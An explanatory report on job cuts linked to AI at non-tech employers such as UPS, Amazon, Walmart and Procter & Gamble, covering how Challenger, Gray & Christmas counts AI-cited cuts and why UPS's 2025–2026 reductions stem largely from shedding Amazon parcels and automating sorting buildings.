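# AI-linked workforce cuts outside the tech industry: UPS, Amazon, Walmart, Goldman Sachs and Accenture

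## What it means for a job cut to be linked to AI

AI-linked workforce cuts are reductions in staff or planned hiring that someone has connected with artificial intelligence. Sometimes the employer makes the connection, as when a chief executive writes to staff that AI will let the company run with fewer people. Sometimes a journalist, a bank analyst or the keeper of an online layoff list makes it. Many of the best-known examples came from software companies, but during 2025 and 2026 people also linked AI to cuts at delivery, retail, finance and consulting firms, including UPS, Amazon, Walmart, Goldman Sachs and Accenture.

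An *AI-cited cut* is one for which the employer itself named AI as a reason. *AI-linked cut* is a wider term that also includes cuts that only the press, analysts or trackers connected with AI. Accenture's departures are AI-linked because Fortune (2025) counted them among that year's AI-related layoffs, whatever Accenture said about them. Some cases are harder to classify. Axios' *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025) quoted a blog post by Beth Galetti, a senior vice president at Amazon, who called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and then said Amazon needed "fewer layers and more ownership". Galetti mentioned AI alongside the cut but did not claim in those sentences that AI had taken over anybody's work, so careful readers could disagree about whether the cut was AI-cited.

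### How a cut reaches the payroll

An *announced job cut* is a reduction that an employer says it plans. It may take years, and it may happen without dismissals. In November 2026, for example, the consumer-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026) mentioned the plan among that month's news in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count of announced US job cuts from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

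*Headcount* is the number of people on an employer's payroll at a given date. A company can lower it in several ways. In a *layoff*, the employer dismisses people because it no longer wants the job done or no longer wants to pay for it. In a *buyout*, it pays people to leave voluntarily. UPS offered its drivers $150,000 each to leave and not seek work there again, according to 95.5 WSB's *UPS plans major job cuts while hiring 100,000 temporary holiday workers* (2026). In *attrition*, the employer doesn't replace people who leave of their own accord. In a *hiring freeze*, it temporarily stops recruiting, so current employees stay but the posts of those who leave remain empty until the freeze ends.

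Millbrook Parcels, an invented firm, has 1,000 employees. In an ordinary year, 100 of them leave for their own reasons and the firm hires 100 others.

| What Millbrook does | Movements during the year | Headcount in December |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a cut of 100 jobs, to start next year | 100 ordinary leavers, 100 hires | 1,000 |
| Lays off 100 people | 100 dismissals, 100 ordinary leavers, 100 hires | 900 |
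| Offers a buyout, and closes the posts of the 60 who accept | 60 paid exits, 100 ordinary leavers, 100 hires | 940 |
| Relies on attrition | 100 ordinary leavers, no hires | 900 |
| Freezes hiring until the end of June, then refills the empty posts | 100 ordinary leavers, 100 hires, all after June | 1,000, after a low of 950 |

The layoff and the attrition plan end at the same headcount, but only the layoff puts people out of work against their will. An announced cut can also produce fewer layoffs than its headline number. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amazon gave US staff in affected jobs 90 days to look for another role inside the company before severance. Suppose Millbrook does the same, and 30 of its 100 affected workers move into vacancies that outsiders would otherwise have filled. Headcount still falls to 900, but Millbrook has laid off 70 people and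 hired 70. Reading "100 job cuts" as "100 people out of work" would overcount the layoffs by 30.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* divides departures into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations such as retirements. A driver who takes a buyout leaves voluntarily, so the departure counts as a quit or, if the driver is retiring, under other separations. The end of a seasonal job counts as a layoff. UPS planned to hire about 100,000 seasonal workers for the 2026 holidays while cutting up to 30,000 permanent jobs, so its headcount could rise in December despite the cuts. Contractors and agency staff are on another firm's payroll, so a company that drops an outside call centre shows no change in headcount.

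A *WARN notice* is the advance warning that US law requires larger employers to give before a mass layoff. These notices cover only layoffs above a certain size and miss gradual reductions in staff, which *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues are more typical when AI substitutes for workers.

### Sorting machines, generative AI and AI agents

"AI" in a layoff story can refer to very different technologies. One is *conventional automation*, meaning machines and software that repeat a set operation by fixed rules, such as a conveyor that scans a label and tips the parcel into the right chute, a robot arm that stacks boxes, or a program that runs the payroll. This technology is decades old, and the physical kind needs buildings, capital and time to install. Physical automation mainly takes over handling and sorting.

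*Generative AI* is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text, images or code and produces new text, images or code on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made it widely known. In the simplest use, a person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An *AI agent* uses the same kind of technology to carry out a task in several steps, using other software along the way. If a customer complains about a lost parcel, a chatbot can draft an apology for an employee to send, while an agent can look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund and close the case.

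That difference affects how to judge which jobs are at risk. Economists often use *AI exposure*, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could perform or speed up. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* argues that task-by-task scores cannot account for a system that completes the whole workflow. If an assistant does six of a clerk's ten tasks, a smaller job remains, but the job may disappear if a system also moves the work from one task to the next.

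Reports often merge AI with other kinds of automation. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, attributed part of November 2026's rise in announced cuts to companies "reorganizing around automation and AI", as Blumenfeld quoted him. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025) keeps a running tally of companies that named either AI or automation. At UPS, automation mostly means parcel handling, and *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue* (Yamanouchi, 2026) reported that the company was adding more of it in 2026 while carrying fewer packages. The use of sorting machines doesn't show how much office work a language model can do. Some newer warehouse robots do use machine learning to recognise objects, so a company can accurately call them AI, but it is still worth checking in each case which technology did the work.

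### Routes from AI to a cut

AI can lead to a smaller or different workforce in at least five ways. In a sixth case, AI has little to do with the cut and serves only as the explanation.

*Task replacement* is the route most people imagine: a company cuts jobs because an AI system already does work that the departing staff did. The system need not do a whole job. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a study of a large call centre where an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15%. At that rate, about 87 agents can handle the work of 100. A manager can then take more calls, shorten the queue, or let 13 agents go, and only the last choice is a job cut. eWeek's *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (2026) quoted Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, saying that its AI agents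 had reduced the number of support cases and that it no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles". In this case, task replacement reduced the workforce through attrition.

To establish task replacement, an outsider would want to know whether the system went live before the cut, how many cases it completes without human help, and whether the people who left had worked on those cases. Output should also hold up after the cut, without rehiring or a new overseas contractor doing the same work. Companies rarely publish this evidence, and a job's high exposure to AI shows only that replacement was possible.

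In an *anticipatory cut*, managers remove staff now because they expect AI to do the work later. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that firms that make headlines for AI layoffs often write "We expect that AI will cover this work", and added, "They're just hoping." The verb tense is a decent first test, but a better one is whether the company can point to a working system at the date of the cut. A later wave of rehiring would suggest that the forecast was wrong. These cuts seem to be common. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed executives for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, and Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* gives the figures. Of 1,006 executives, 39% reported low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI and 21% reported large ones, while only 2% reported large reductions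 tied to AI already in use.

In a *budget shift*, a company cuts its payroll to fund AI, largely regardless of whether AI can do the work. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, cut about 1,600 people in March 2026. TechTarget's *Is AI replacing jobs?* quotes Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, who wrote that this was "to self-fund further investment in AI". A budget shift shows up in financial accounts as rising AI spending and falling payroll, and the departing staff come from all over the company, including teams whose work AI barely affects. Meta's cuts of May 2026 had the same purpose, according to eWeek. Meta removed about 8,000 jobs. It also closed 6,000 open roles, which saves future wages but takes nobody off the payroll.

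*Headcount restraint* means that an employer holds staff numbers flat, or slows hiring, while the business grows, because it expects AI to do more of the work. If Millbrook's parcel volume rises by a tenth and it would once have hired 100 more people, restraint means ending the year at 1,000 instead of 1,100. Layoff tallies miss those 100 jobs because nobody was dismissed. The link to AI is also hard to prove, because the 1,100 is a guess at what Millbrook would otherwise have done, and firms hire less in a weak economy too. Useful evidence would be output per employee rising after AI came in, and vacancies falling faster in AI-exposed jobs than in the firm's other jobs. According to SIEPR, human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* cited a further report by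 Davenport and Srinivasan, which found that 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in expectation of AI gains.

A company may also dismiss people because it judges that their skills no longer fit and retraining would not help. In this *skills exit*, someone else can take over the work, so headcount may dip and recover. Oakes (2025), in *The AI layoff wave is just beginning*, claims that some employers deliberately use layoffs to adapt to AI faster. If skills are the real reason, the company should be hiring for the new skills at the same time. It should also be able to show what training it offered and how it decided who could not be retrained. Without such records, a skills exit is hard to distinguish from the removal of older or more expensive staff.

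Finally, *AI-washing*, a term modeled on "greenwashing", means naming AI as the reason for cuts that have other causes. TechSpot traces the term's shift from describing products that vendors falsely sold as "AI-powered" to describing layoffs that companies blame on tools not yet working at scale. That usage includes many anticipatory cuts, which are better treated separately. If a manager sincerely expects AI to take over the work and is mistaken, the error is a bad forecast. AI-washing misreports the cause, for example by blaming AI for cuts that followed the loss of a big customer. The signs of AI-washing are therefore evidence of another explanation, such as falling sales, a lost contract, a hiring spree a few years earlier, or jobs that no available AI could do. A company that gives investors one reason and its staff another is also suspect.

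Companies have incentives to under-report AI-driven layoffs as well as to over-report them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026). For example, an employer that wants its remaining staff to embrace AI might prefer not to blame AI for layoffs.

Job cuts often combine these routes. Besides his remark about self-funding, Cannon-Brookes conceded that AI changes which skills Atlassian looks for and, in some areas, how many jobs it has to fill, eWeek reported. The round of 1,600 job cuts therefore combined a budget shift, a skills exit and perhaps task replacement, and no outsider can say how many jobs belong to each.

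### The five employers, June 2025 to November 2026

This report includes Amazon because its workforce is mainly in retail and logistics, although investors and journalists usually class it as a tech company. It has about 1.58 million employees, most of them in warehouses that pack and ship orders, according to Reuters' *Amazon Completes 30,000 Jobs Cut, Open to More* (2026). Chain Store Age puts its corporate staff at roughly 350,000, under a quarter of the total. Amazon also delivers a growing share of its own parcels, which directly affects UPS. The classification is imperfect because the office cuts reached Amazon's cloud-computing and video businesses as well as its shops.

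The chronology stops at the end of November 2026. Days later, Amazon confirmed another round of fewer than 1,000 corporate job cuts (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*).

- **June 2025:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells staff that AI should shrink the corporate workforce within a few years, without giving a number, in a memo that Michigan Public (2025) quoted.
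- **September 2025:** Accenture says it is letting go staff whom it cannot retrain, and gives no total.
- **September 2025:** Walmart says it expects to hold its headcount at about 2.1 million for three years.
- **October 2025:** Goldman Sachs tells staff that it will restrain headcount growth and cut a limited number of roles, and gives no total.
- **28 October 2025:** UPS discloses 48,000 job cuts during 2025.
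- **28 October 2025:** Amazon announces 14,000 corporate job cuts.
- **27 January 2026:** UPS says it will cut up to 30,000 jobs during 2026, the plan that 95.5 WSB described again in October.
- **28 January 2026:** Amazon announces 16,000 more corporate job cuts, for a total of about 30,000 since October.
- **May 2026:** Walmart says it will cut or relocate about 1,000 corporate jobs, a year after cutting 1,500.
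- **Early October 2026:** Amazon cuts fewer than 1,000 corporate jobs, according to The News International's *Amazon announces 1,000 corporate job cuts, primarily targeting retail division* (2026).
- **Late October 2026:** Amazon cuts hundreds more jobs, according to Miller (2026), in *Amazon reportedly cutting hundreds more jobs*.

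## How AI-cited job cuts are counted

The most widely quoted US figures on AI-cited job cuts come from the Challenger report, published by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. The firm began listing AI as a separate reason for job cuts in 2023. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, puts the running total at 214,218 by the end of November 2026, with two-thirds of those cuts from 2026.

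All 214,218 are planned cuts that employers attributed to AI. How close that total is to the number of people who lost work to AI depends on how the firm counts cuts from press releases.

### From an announcement to a total

The count starts with announcements by US-based employers. CME Group, an exchange operator, defines the report as a tally of corporate layoff announcements based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. The report must also draw on other sources, because the November 2026 edition mentions Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030, which the company presented to investors without naming any plants.

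The number of job-cut plans and the number of jobs cut often don't rise and fall together, because one plan can cover ten jobs or 30,000. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists nearly 450 plans for that month and roughly 350 for March 2025. Federal government cuts still made March's job total much higher, at 275,240 according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, compared with 153,074 in October.

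The firm then counts the jobs in each plan, which can include vacancies that the employer closes and hiring plans that it withdraws, as well as the jobs of current staff, according to CME Group. So the 6,000 open roles that Meta closed in May 2026 could be counted too. Some cuts happen at once, some happen later, and some never happen because circumstances change.

Next, the firm assigns an industry, a state and a reason. The reason comes from the employer's own announcement, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that this is no independent measure of what drove a cut. Blumenfeld's report for November 2025 shows what the reasons look like in practice:

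| Reason | Cuts announced in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restructuring | 20,217 |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 17,140 |
| Market and economic conditions | 15,755 |
| Artificial intelligence | 6,280 |
| Tariffs | 2,061 |

These headings overlap. If an insurer shuts a claims office because software now handles the claims, it could truthfully call the cut a closing, a restructuring or a consequence of AI. Blumenfeld gives no rule for employers that offer several reasons. Amazon's announcement of 14,000 corporate cuts in October 2025 mentioned AI but did not give it as the reason, so the cuts could plausibly go under AI or restructuring. Fortune (2025) put that month's AI-cited cuts at 31,039. Amazon's cuts would make up 45% of that total if they were counted under AI.

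The firm also counts task replacement, anticipatory cuts and budget shifts together under AI, as long as the employer mentions AI. Andy Challenger, its chief revenue officer, seems unconcerned about this. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying in April that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

The last step is dating the cuts, and the firm appears to count all of a plan's cuts in the month the employer announces it, however long the plan takes. In January 2026 it recorded 31,243 cuts in transportation, mainly because of a UPS plan to cut 30,000 jobs over the whole year, according to Trading Economics' *December US Job Cuts Lowest in 17 Months*. CME Group warns that the firm's report does not separate short-term from long-term plans.

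Reversals don't reduce the total either. In September 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas found 5,656 cases in which eight government agencies had rescinded layoffs or tried to rehire people. Its *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) explains that the firm added these cases to its hiring figures, so the original cuts stayed in the count.

The count leaves out attrition and limits on headcount unless the employer announces a cut. Walmart's forecast that its headcount will stay flat for three years adds nothing to the total. The count covers only US-based employers, so it excludes, for example, an announcement by the British bank HSBC about jobs in London.

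### The AI-cited cuts of 2026

The table shows the Challenger count for 2026. Blumenfeld gives the overall totals for May, October and November, Trading Economics those for January to March, and CME Group those for July and August. The totals for April, June and September come from *美国10月挑战者企业裁员43994人* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Where the AI columns are blank, the next subtotal includes that month's AI-cited cuts.

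| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-cited cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | | |
| February | 48,307 | | |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | | |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | | |
| July | 33,429 | | |
| *January to July* | *477,033* | *112,713* | *24%* |
| August | 52,881 | | |
| September | 43,281 | | |
| *August and September* | *96,162* | *7,423* | *8%* |
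| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| *January to November* | *692,510* | *142,393* | *21%* |

The AI-cited figure for March comes from Trading Economics, those for May and October from Lichtenberg, and the one for January to July from Human Resources Director. International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives the figures for November and the year to date. The figure for August and September is what remains after subtracting the others.

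A single month's figure is nearly useless as a guide to the trend in AI-cited cuts. May and November together account for 42% of the year's total, while August, September and October account for 6%. Multiplying May's figure by twelve would give about 463,000 cuts a year, while October's would give about 15,000. The monthly figures also varied widely in 2025, falling from 31,039 in October to 6,280 in November and, by subtraction from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), to 142 in December.

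Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and for 142,393 in the same months of 2026, a rise of 160%. AI's share of all cuts rose faster, from 5% to 21%, because other cuts fell by half. Much of that fall occurred because the 2025 total included 293,753 cuts to federal workers and contractors by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the federal cost-cutting body. Without those cuts, AI's share in 2025 would have been about 6%, so most of the increase in share remains when they are excluded.

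The increase in the Challenger count may mean that employers cut more jobs because of AI, or that they became more willing to cite AI as the reason for cuts they would once have called restructuring.

AI was not the leading reason for the year. Before the November figures came in, Lichtenberg reported 130,531 cuts that employers blamed on market and economic conditions, compared with 121,401 blamed on AI through October. November probably widened the gap. Employers attributed a third of that month's cuts to market and economic conditions and 28% to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which carries a story from The Hill. It quotes Andy Challenger saying that AI "was back in a big way" and that the companies citing it now included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies".

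### Which industries the cuts came from

Can the industry figures confirm that AI-cited cuts have spread beyond tech? Blumenfeld gives these totals for the first eleven months of each year, apart from the 2025 figure for warehousing, which follows from the percentage change:

| Industry | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 153,536 | 178,450 | up 16% |
| Consumer products | 43,337 | 51,131 | up 18% |
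| Transportation | 16,777 | 45,685 | up 172% |
| Warehousing | about 93,000 | 21,355 | down 77% |
| Retail | 91,954 | 20,932 | down 77% |
| Insurance | 5,973 | 13,921 | up 133% |

These numbers cover cuts for every reason, so the transportation total includes jobs lost when a trucking firm loses a contract as well as jobs lost when one automates its depots. Blumenfeld's full text for November 2025 gives totals by industry and by reason but doesn't break down the AI-cited cuts by industry, and no such breakdown for 2026 has turned up in coverage of the later reports. The 172% rise in transportation therefore doesn't measure AI's effect on transport jobs.

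At least two-thirds of the job cuts for which employers cited AI in November must have come from outside the technology industry. Employers in all industries cited AI for 20,992 cuts that month, while technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons combined. Even if technology companies had cited AI for every cut, the other 14,043 must have come from other industries. The same calculation gives no minimum for the year as a whole, because technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, more than the 142,393 for which employers in all industries cited AI.

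The changes in the table also need careful reading, because a few large plans and the choice of industry label can produce them. Without the 30,000 cuts that UPS announced in January, the 2026 transportation total would be 15,685, slightly less than the year before. UPS had also disclosed 48,000 cuts in October 2025, yet the firm's transportation total for the first eleven months of that year was only 16,777. Most of those 48,000 must have been counted in another industry, most likely warehousing. If so, UPS's cuts raised the warehousing total in 2025 and the transportation total in 2026, and part of the contrast between the two industries comes from how the cuts were classified. Cuts in the two industries combined fell by about 39%, much like announced cuts in general.

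Similarly, the 16,000 corporate cuts Amazon announced in January 2026 probably count as technology rather than retail. If they all counted as retail, every other US retailer together would have announced fewer than 5,000 cuts in eleven months, which is hard to believe when the industry announced 3,290 in November 2025 alone.

Insurance is a smaller industry in the count, so one month can make up much of its annual total. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly figure on record and 41% of their total for 2026. Allstate was one of the companies Andy Challenger singled out.

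### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

The other company he singled out was Procter & Gamble, whose plan shows how much a single announcement can change these statistics. On 19 November 2026, Luc Reynaert, the company's chief product supply officer, told investors that it would cut its product-supply workforce (the people who make and move its goods, including contractors) by 20% to 30% by 2030.

Reynaert said product supply was becoming more automated and much would depend on having staff who could expand and fine-tune the new systems, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report. The cuts are part of a programme called Supply 3.0, which also covers digitization, staff training and steadier supply. P&G presented the cuts as part of a continuing effort to lower supply-chain costs, and it expects to save $1.8 billion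 a year by the end of the decade.

Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, adds that the company wants a "self-orchestrating" supply network that senses demand in real time, and is automating processes that used to involve several handoffs. Its chief executive, Shailesh Jejurikar, also spoke of using more AI to speed up processes. But P&G was also under cost pressure, as it expected higher commodity costs to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in its 2027 financial year. Brian Jacobsen, an economic strategist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the promised savings would only offset higher energy and freight costs.

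24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026), summarizing a radio programme on which Andy Challenger spoke, treats this as an AI-cited cut. But Reynaert's reported words are about automation, which in a factory need not involve generative AI. If a large part of November's 20,992 is factory and warehouse jobs at one consumer-goods company, that figure is a very poor measure of what language models did to office work.

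The size of the plan is also uncertain because P&G gave no headcount. Sellers estimates roughly 10,000 to 15,000 jobs, based on the company's 104,000 employees, 49% of them in manufacturing. *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), in the Austrian business magazine trend, cites an earlier company filing that put staff in the affected areas at 52,000 in 35 countries, which leads to nearly the same range. Puri (2026) gives a figure of up to 7,000 in *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*. That looks like a mix-up with an older plan, since P&G (2025) had announced cuts of up to 7,000 *non-manufacturing* roles the year before.

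Blumenfeld mentions the 2030 plan but not how many jobs the firm entered for it. Industry and state totals suggest the number was large. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November 2026, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790, the most of any state. An entry of about 15,000 would explain roughly all of the increase in both the industry and the state, while an entry of 10,000 would leave thousands of cuts in each unexplained.

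The inference, then, is that the firm booked something like the top of the range, in one month and in one state, for cuts that may take until 2030 and that will fall partly on workers abroad. If it also filed the whole plan under AI, the effect on November would be as follows:

| November 2026 | As published | Without 10,000 jobs | Without 15,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 75,321 | 65,321 | 60,321 |
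| Rise from October | 71% | 48% | 37% |
| AI-cited cuts | 20,992 | 10,992 | 5,992 |
| AI share | 28% | 17% | 10% |

November would still be well above October in every version, but the evidence that AI-cited cuts had moved beyond tech would be much weaker. At least 14,043 of November's AI-cited cuts came from outside the technology industry, and on this reading Procter & Gamble could account for all of them.

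### Goldman Sachs's count and the press trackers

Two economists at Goldman Sachs, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, keep a separate count, which Lichtenberg reported. By their reckoning, companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and the end of October 2026. The economists include a cut only if the company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason, so they also miss attrition. The bank separately uses a model to estimate monthly job losses.

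Challenger's total through October was 193,226, about 15,000 lower. The two counts also nearly agree for October alone, at roughly 1,200 and 1,265. This agreement doesn't confirm that AI caused the cuts, because both counts rely on what employers say, and an employer that wrongly blames AI introduces the same error into both.

Press trackers give much larger numbers. Duarte's tally, last updated on 2 October, draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and news reports. It counts 172,871 employees affected worldwide in 2026, at just 37 companies. Its figure for 2025 is 150,606, nearly three times Challenger's 54,836 for the United States.

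Some of the gap comes from geography, since the list includes foreign employers such as HSBC and the Indian IT company TCS. The rest depends on what counts as a link to AI. Duarte's stated rule is that the company, or reporting about it, directly named AI or automation as a driver. Yet the evidence for the 1,700 cuts listed at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, is that it had record orders thanks to the AI boom. In the quotation, ASML's finance chief says the company was making changes from a position of strength and does not blame AI for the cuts. The list also includes UPS, as well as 11,000 jobs at Accenture based on a statement about staff skills.

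Like Challenger, Duarte counts a multi-year target in the year it is announced. In 2024, when the list covered only eight companies, Citigroup's target of 20,000 roles made up 47% of the total of 42,698. The page describes the 2026 figure as roles that "have already been cut", but under this rule the figure can include cuts that are only planned.

### WARN notices and New York's question about automation

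WARN notices are closer to actual dismissals, because employers file them for particular sites and dates. Blake (2026) used them in *List of companies laying off employees in December* to find more than 4,000 US workers due to lose their jobs in December 2026. More than half worked for the ice-cream maker Dreyer's, which had filed notices for 1,543 people in California and 803 in Maryland. The total isn't directly comparable with the 75,321 cuts in November's Challenger report, because Challenger adds up plans in the month employers announce them, while Blake's list covers large layoffs due to take effect within one month.

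Employers don't have to say in an ordinary WARN notice whether technology played a part in the layoffs, so the notices would be a poor source on AI even if they covered every layoff. In March 2025, New York State tried to fill that gap by adding a question to its form, which employers must answer, about whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the layoffs. Those who answer yes are asked which technology, such as AI or robotics.

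The question has an advantage over a press release because employers answer it on an official form, which isn't aimed at investors. But a manager who expects AI to do the work next year, or who is cutting payroll to pay for computing, could honestly answer no. An unticked box is therefore weak evidence that AI was irrelevant. Mentions of AI on earnings calls are also weak evidence that it did the work. The form covers only large layoffs in New York, so a company with a 2030 target, such as Procter & Gamble, would not face the question until it scheduled such a layoff there.

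## Logistics: UPS, fewer Amazon parcels and automated buildings

UPS announced up to 78,000 job cuts for 2025 and 2026 combined, more than twice Amazon's total, and press lists include it among companies laying people off because of AI. UPS itself attributes the cuts mostly to choosing to carry fewer parcels for Amazon, closing buildings it no longer needed, and putting a larger share of the remaining parcels through buildings with sorting machines.

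### Why UPS gave up Amazon parcels

By early 2025, Amazon was UPS's largest customer and brought in over a tenth of its revenue, according to *UPS ditched Amazon to be more profitable* (Ivanova, 2025). That January, after almost 30 years of working with Amazon, UPS announced a deal to cut the number of Amazon parcels it handled by more than half by the second half of 2026, Virginia Business reported. UPS cut its daily Amazon deliveries by about a million parcels in 2025 and by about another million in the first half of 2026. Carol Tomé, its chief executive, told investors that the deliveries it was dropping were "not profitable for us, nor a healthy fit for our network".

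Distance was part of the problem. Brian Dykes, the UPS finance chief, told Fortune (2025) that Amazon designed its warehouses for short trips to the customer, while UPS designed its network for long hauls and complicated shipments. When a parcel starts 20 miles from its destination, UPS makes little use of its aircraft and sorting hubs but still needs a driver's time. About 60% of the Amazon business lost money, according to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing*. UPS kept better-paying work, such as returns and shipments from independent retailers that sell through Amazon's site.

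Fewer parcels mean fewer hours of unloading, sorting and driving. They also leave buildings half empty but still in need of supervisors and a crew for each shift, so it is cheaper to close some and send their parcels elsewhere. UPS (2026) calls this consolidation Network Reconfiguration and describes it as an expansion of Network of the Future, an existing plan to automate and merge sorting operations. Losing Amazon's parcels let UPS close more buildings than it otherwise would have. Because one programme covers both closures and automation, nobody outside the company can cleanly separate the job cuts caused by lost parcels from those caused by new machines.

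FedEx, UPS's main American rival, is following a similar strategy, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026). Investors want both companies to raise their margins by concentrating on higher-value shipments, and they would want this even without AI.

### What the 48,000 and the 30,000 contain

In April 2025 UPS planned to cut 20,000 jobs and close 73 buildings. Both numbers had grown by October, and in January 2026 the company added a second year of cuts.

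| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon parcels removed | about 1 million a day | about 1 million a day |
| Buildings closed | 93 | 24 planned for the first half |
| Operational positions cut | about 34,000 | up to 30,000 |
| Management positions cut | about 14,000 | no figure |
| Savings | $3.5 billion | about $3 billion (target) |

The operational workforce includes drivers and package handlers (Bloomberg Law, *UPS to Cut Another 30,000 Jobs in Sweeping Cost-Savings Push*, 2026). Most of the 34,000 posts were part-time, Dykes told Fortune. UPS seems to have closed more buildings than it first named for 2026. Kulisch (2026), in *UPS reorganization prioritizes global logistics over parcel delivery*, counts 150 sorting centres closed over 18 months, 33 more than the sum of the two figures in the table.

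Reports disagree about what UPS's 48,000 job cuts include. Fortune reported in October 2025 that they were 34,000 operational jobs and 14,000 management jobs. FreightWaves reported in January 2026 that all 48,000 were operational, including 15,000 seasonal positions. Both descriptions can't fit the same total, so either FreightWaves mislabeled it or UPS had produced a new operational count that happened to reach the same number, with the management cuts counted separately.

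UPS's 2025 total of 48,000 job cuts included 15,000 seasonal positions, so it does not mean that 48,000 people lost year-round jobs. Headcount offers a rough check. UPS reported about 490,000 employees in its 2024 annual report and about 460,000 in its results for the second quarter of 2026. If those figures exclude seasonal staff, the fall of 30,000 is close to the 33,000 cuts that were not seasonal.

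Most of the operational staff who left were not dismissed. Dykes said in CP24's *UPS to eliminate 30,000 more jobs as Amazon volume cuts accelerate* that layoffs were not part of the 2026 plan, and many of the cuts would come from not replacing part-time workers who leave. Kulisch writes that UPS "laid off 30,000 workers", which conflicts with that account and is probably loose wording.

UPS also used buyouts. In 2025 it spent $175 million on voluntary exits for full-time drivers, and about 90% of those who accepted left on 31 August, according to Supply Chain Dive. UPS never published how many accepted, but FreightWaves reports an estimate of 2,000, or about $87,500 a driver. UPS put the cost of its 2026 offer, the Driver Choice Program, at $1.1 billion. At $150,000 each, that pays for at most 7,300 drivers, or about a quarter of the 30,000 positions. Most of the remaining cuts would have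 to come from attrition.

### The hours behind the 30,000

Dykes also told analysts that UPS would cut about 25 million operating hours in 2026. Spread over 30,000 positions, that is about 833 hours each, or 40% of a full-time year of 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours). Cutting the 30,000 positions therefore removes about 12,000 full-time years of work.

Part-time jobs and mid-year departures lower the average. The table assumes that a part-timer works 20 hours a week. Someone who leaves in July has already worked half the year, so UPS saves only the other half.

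| Position and date of departure | Hours saved in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Full-time, 1 January | 2,080 |
| Full-time, 1 July | 1,040 |
| Part-time, 1 January | 1,040 |
| Part-time, 1 July | 520 |
| *Average implied by UPS's figures* | *833* |

The UPS figure is consistent with a plausible mix of full-time and part-time departures. If 7,300 full-time drivers and 22,700 part-timers leave, UPS saves about 38.8 million hours of work over a full year. To save 25 million of those hours in 2026, they would have to leave around 10 May on average, which fits the timing of the buyout and the Amazon reduction, both of which UPS had finished by late July.

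On these assumptions, the same departures would save nearly 39 million hours in 2027, even if nobody else left. The extra saving in next year's results would therefore not necessarily mean a new round of cuts or better machines. The estimate could be too high or too low. UPS said "up to" 30,000 positions, and if only 25,000 go, the average rises to 1,000 hours. If UPS has again counted seasonal posts, which last only weeks, the year-round posts must average more than 833 hours.

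### What the machines do

In a conventional sorting building, a worker reads the label on each parcel and puts it on the belt for the right destination. In an automated one, scanners and conveyors do that job. People may still unload trailers and fill delivery vans, but the building needs far fewer workers to sort parcels.

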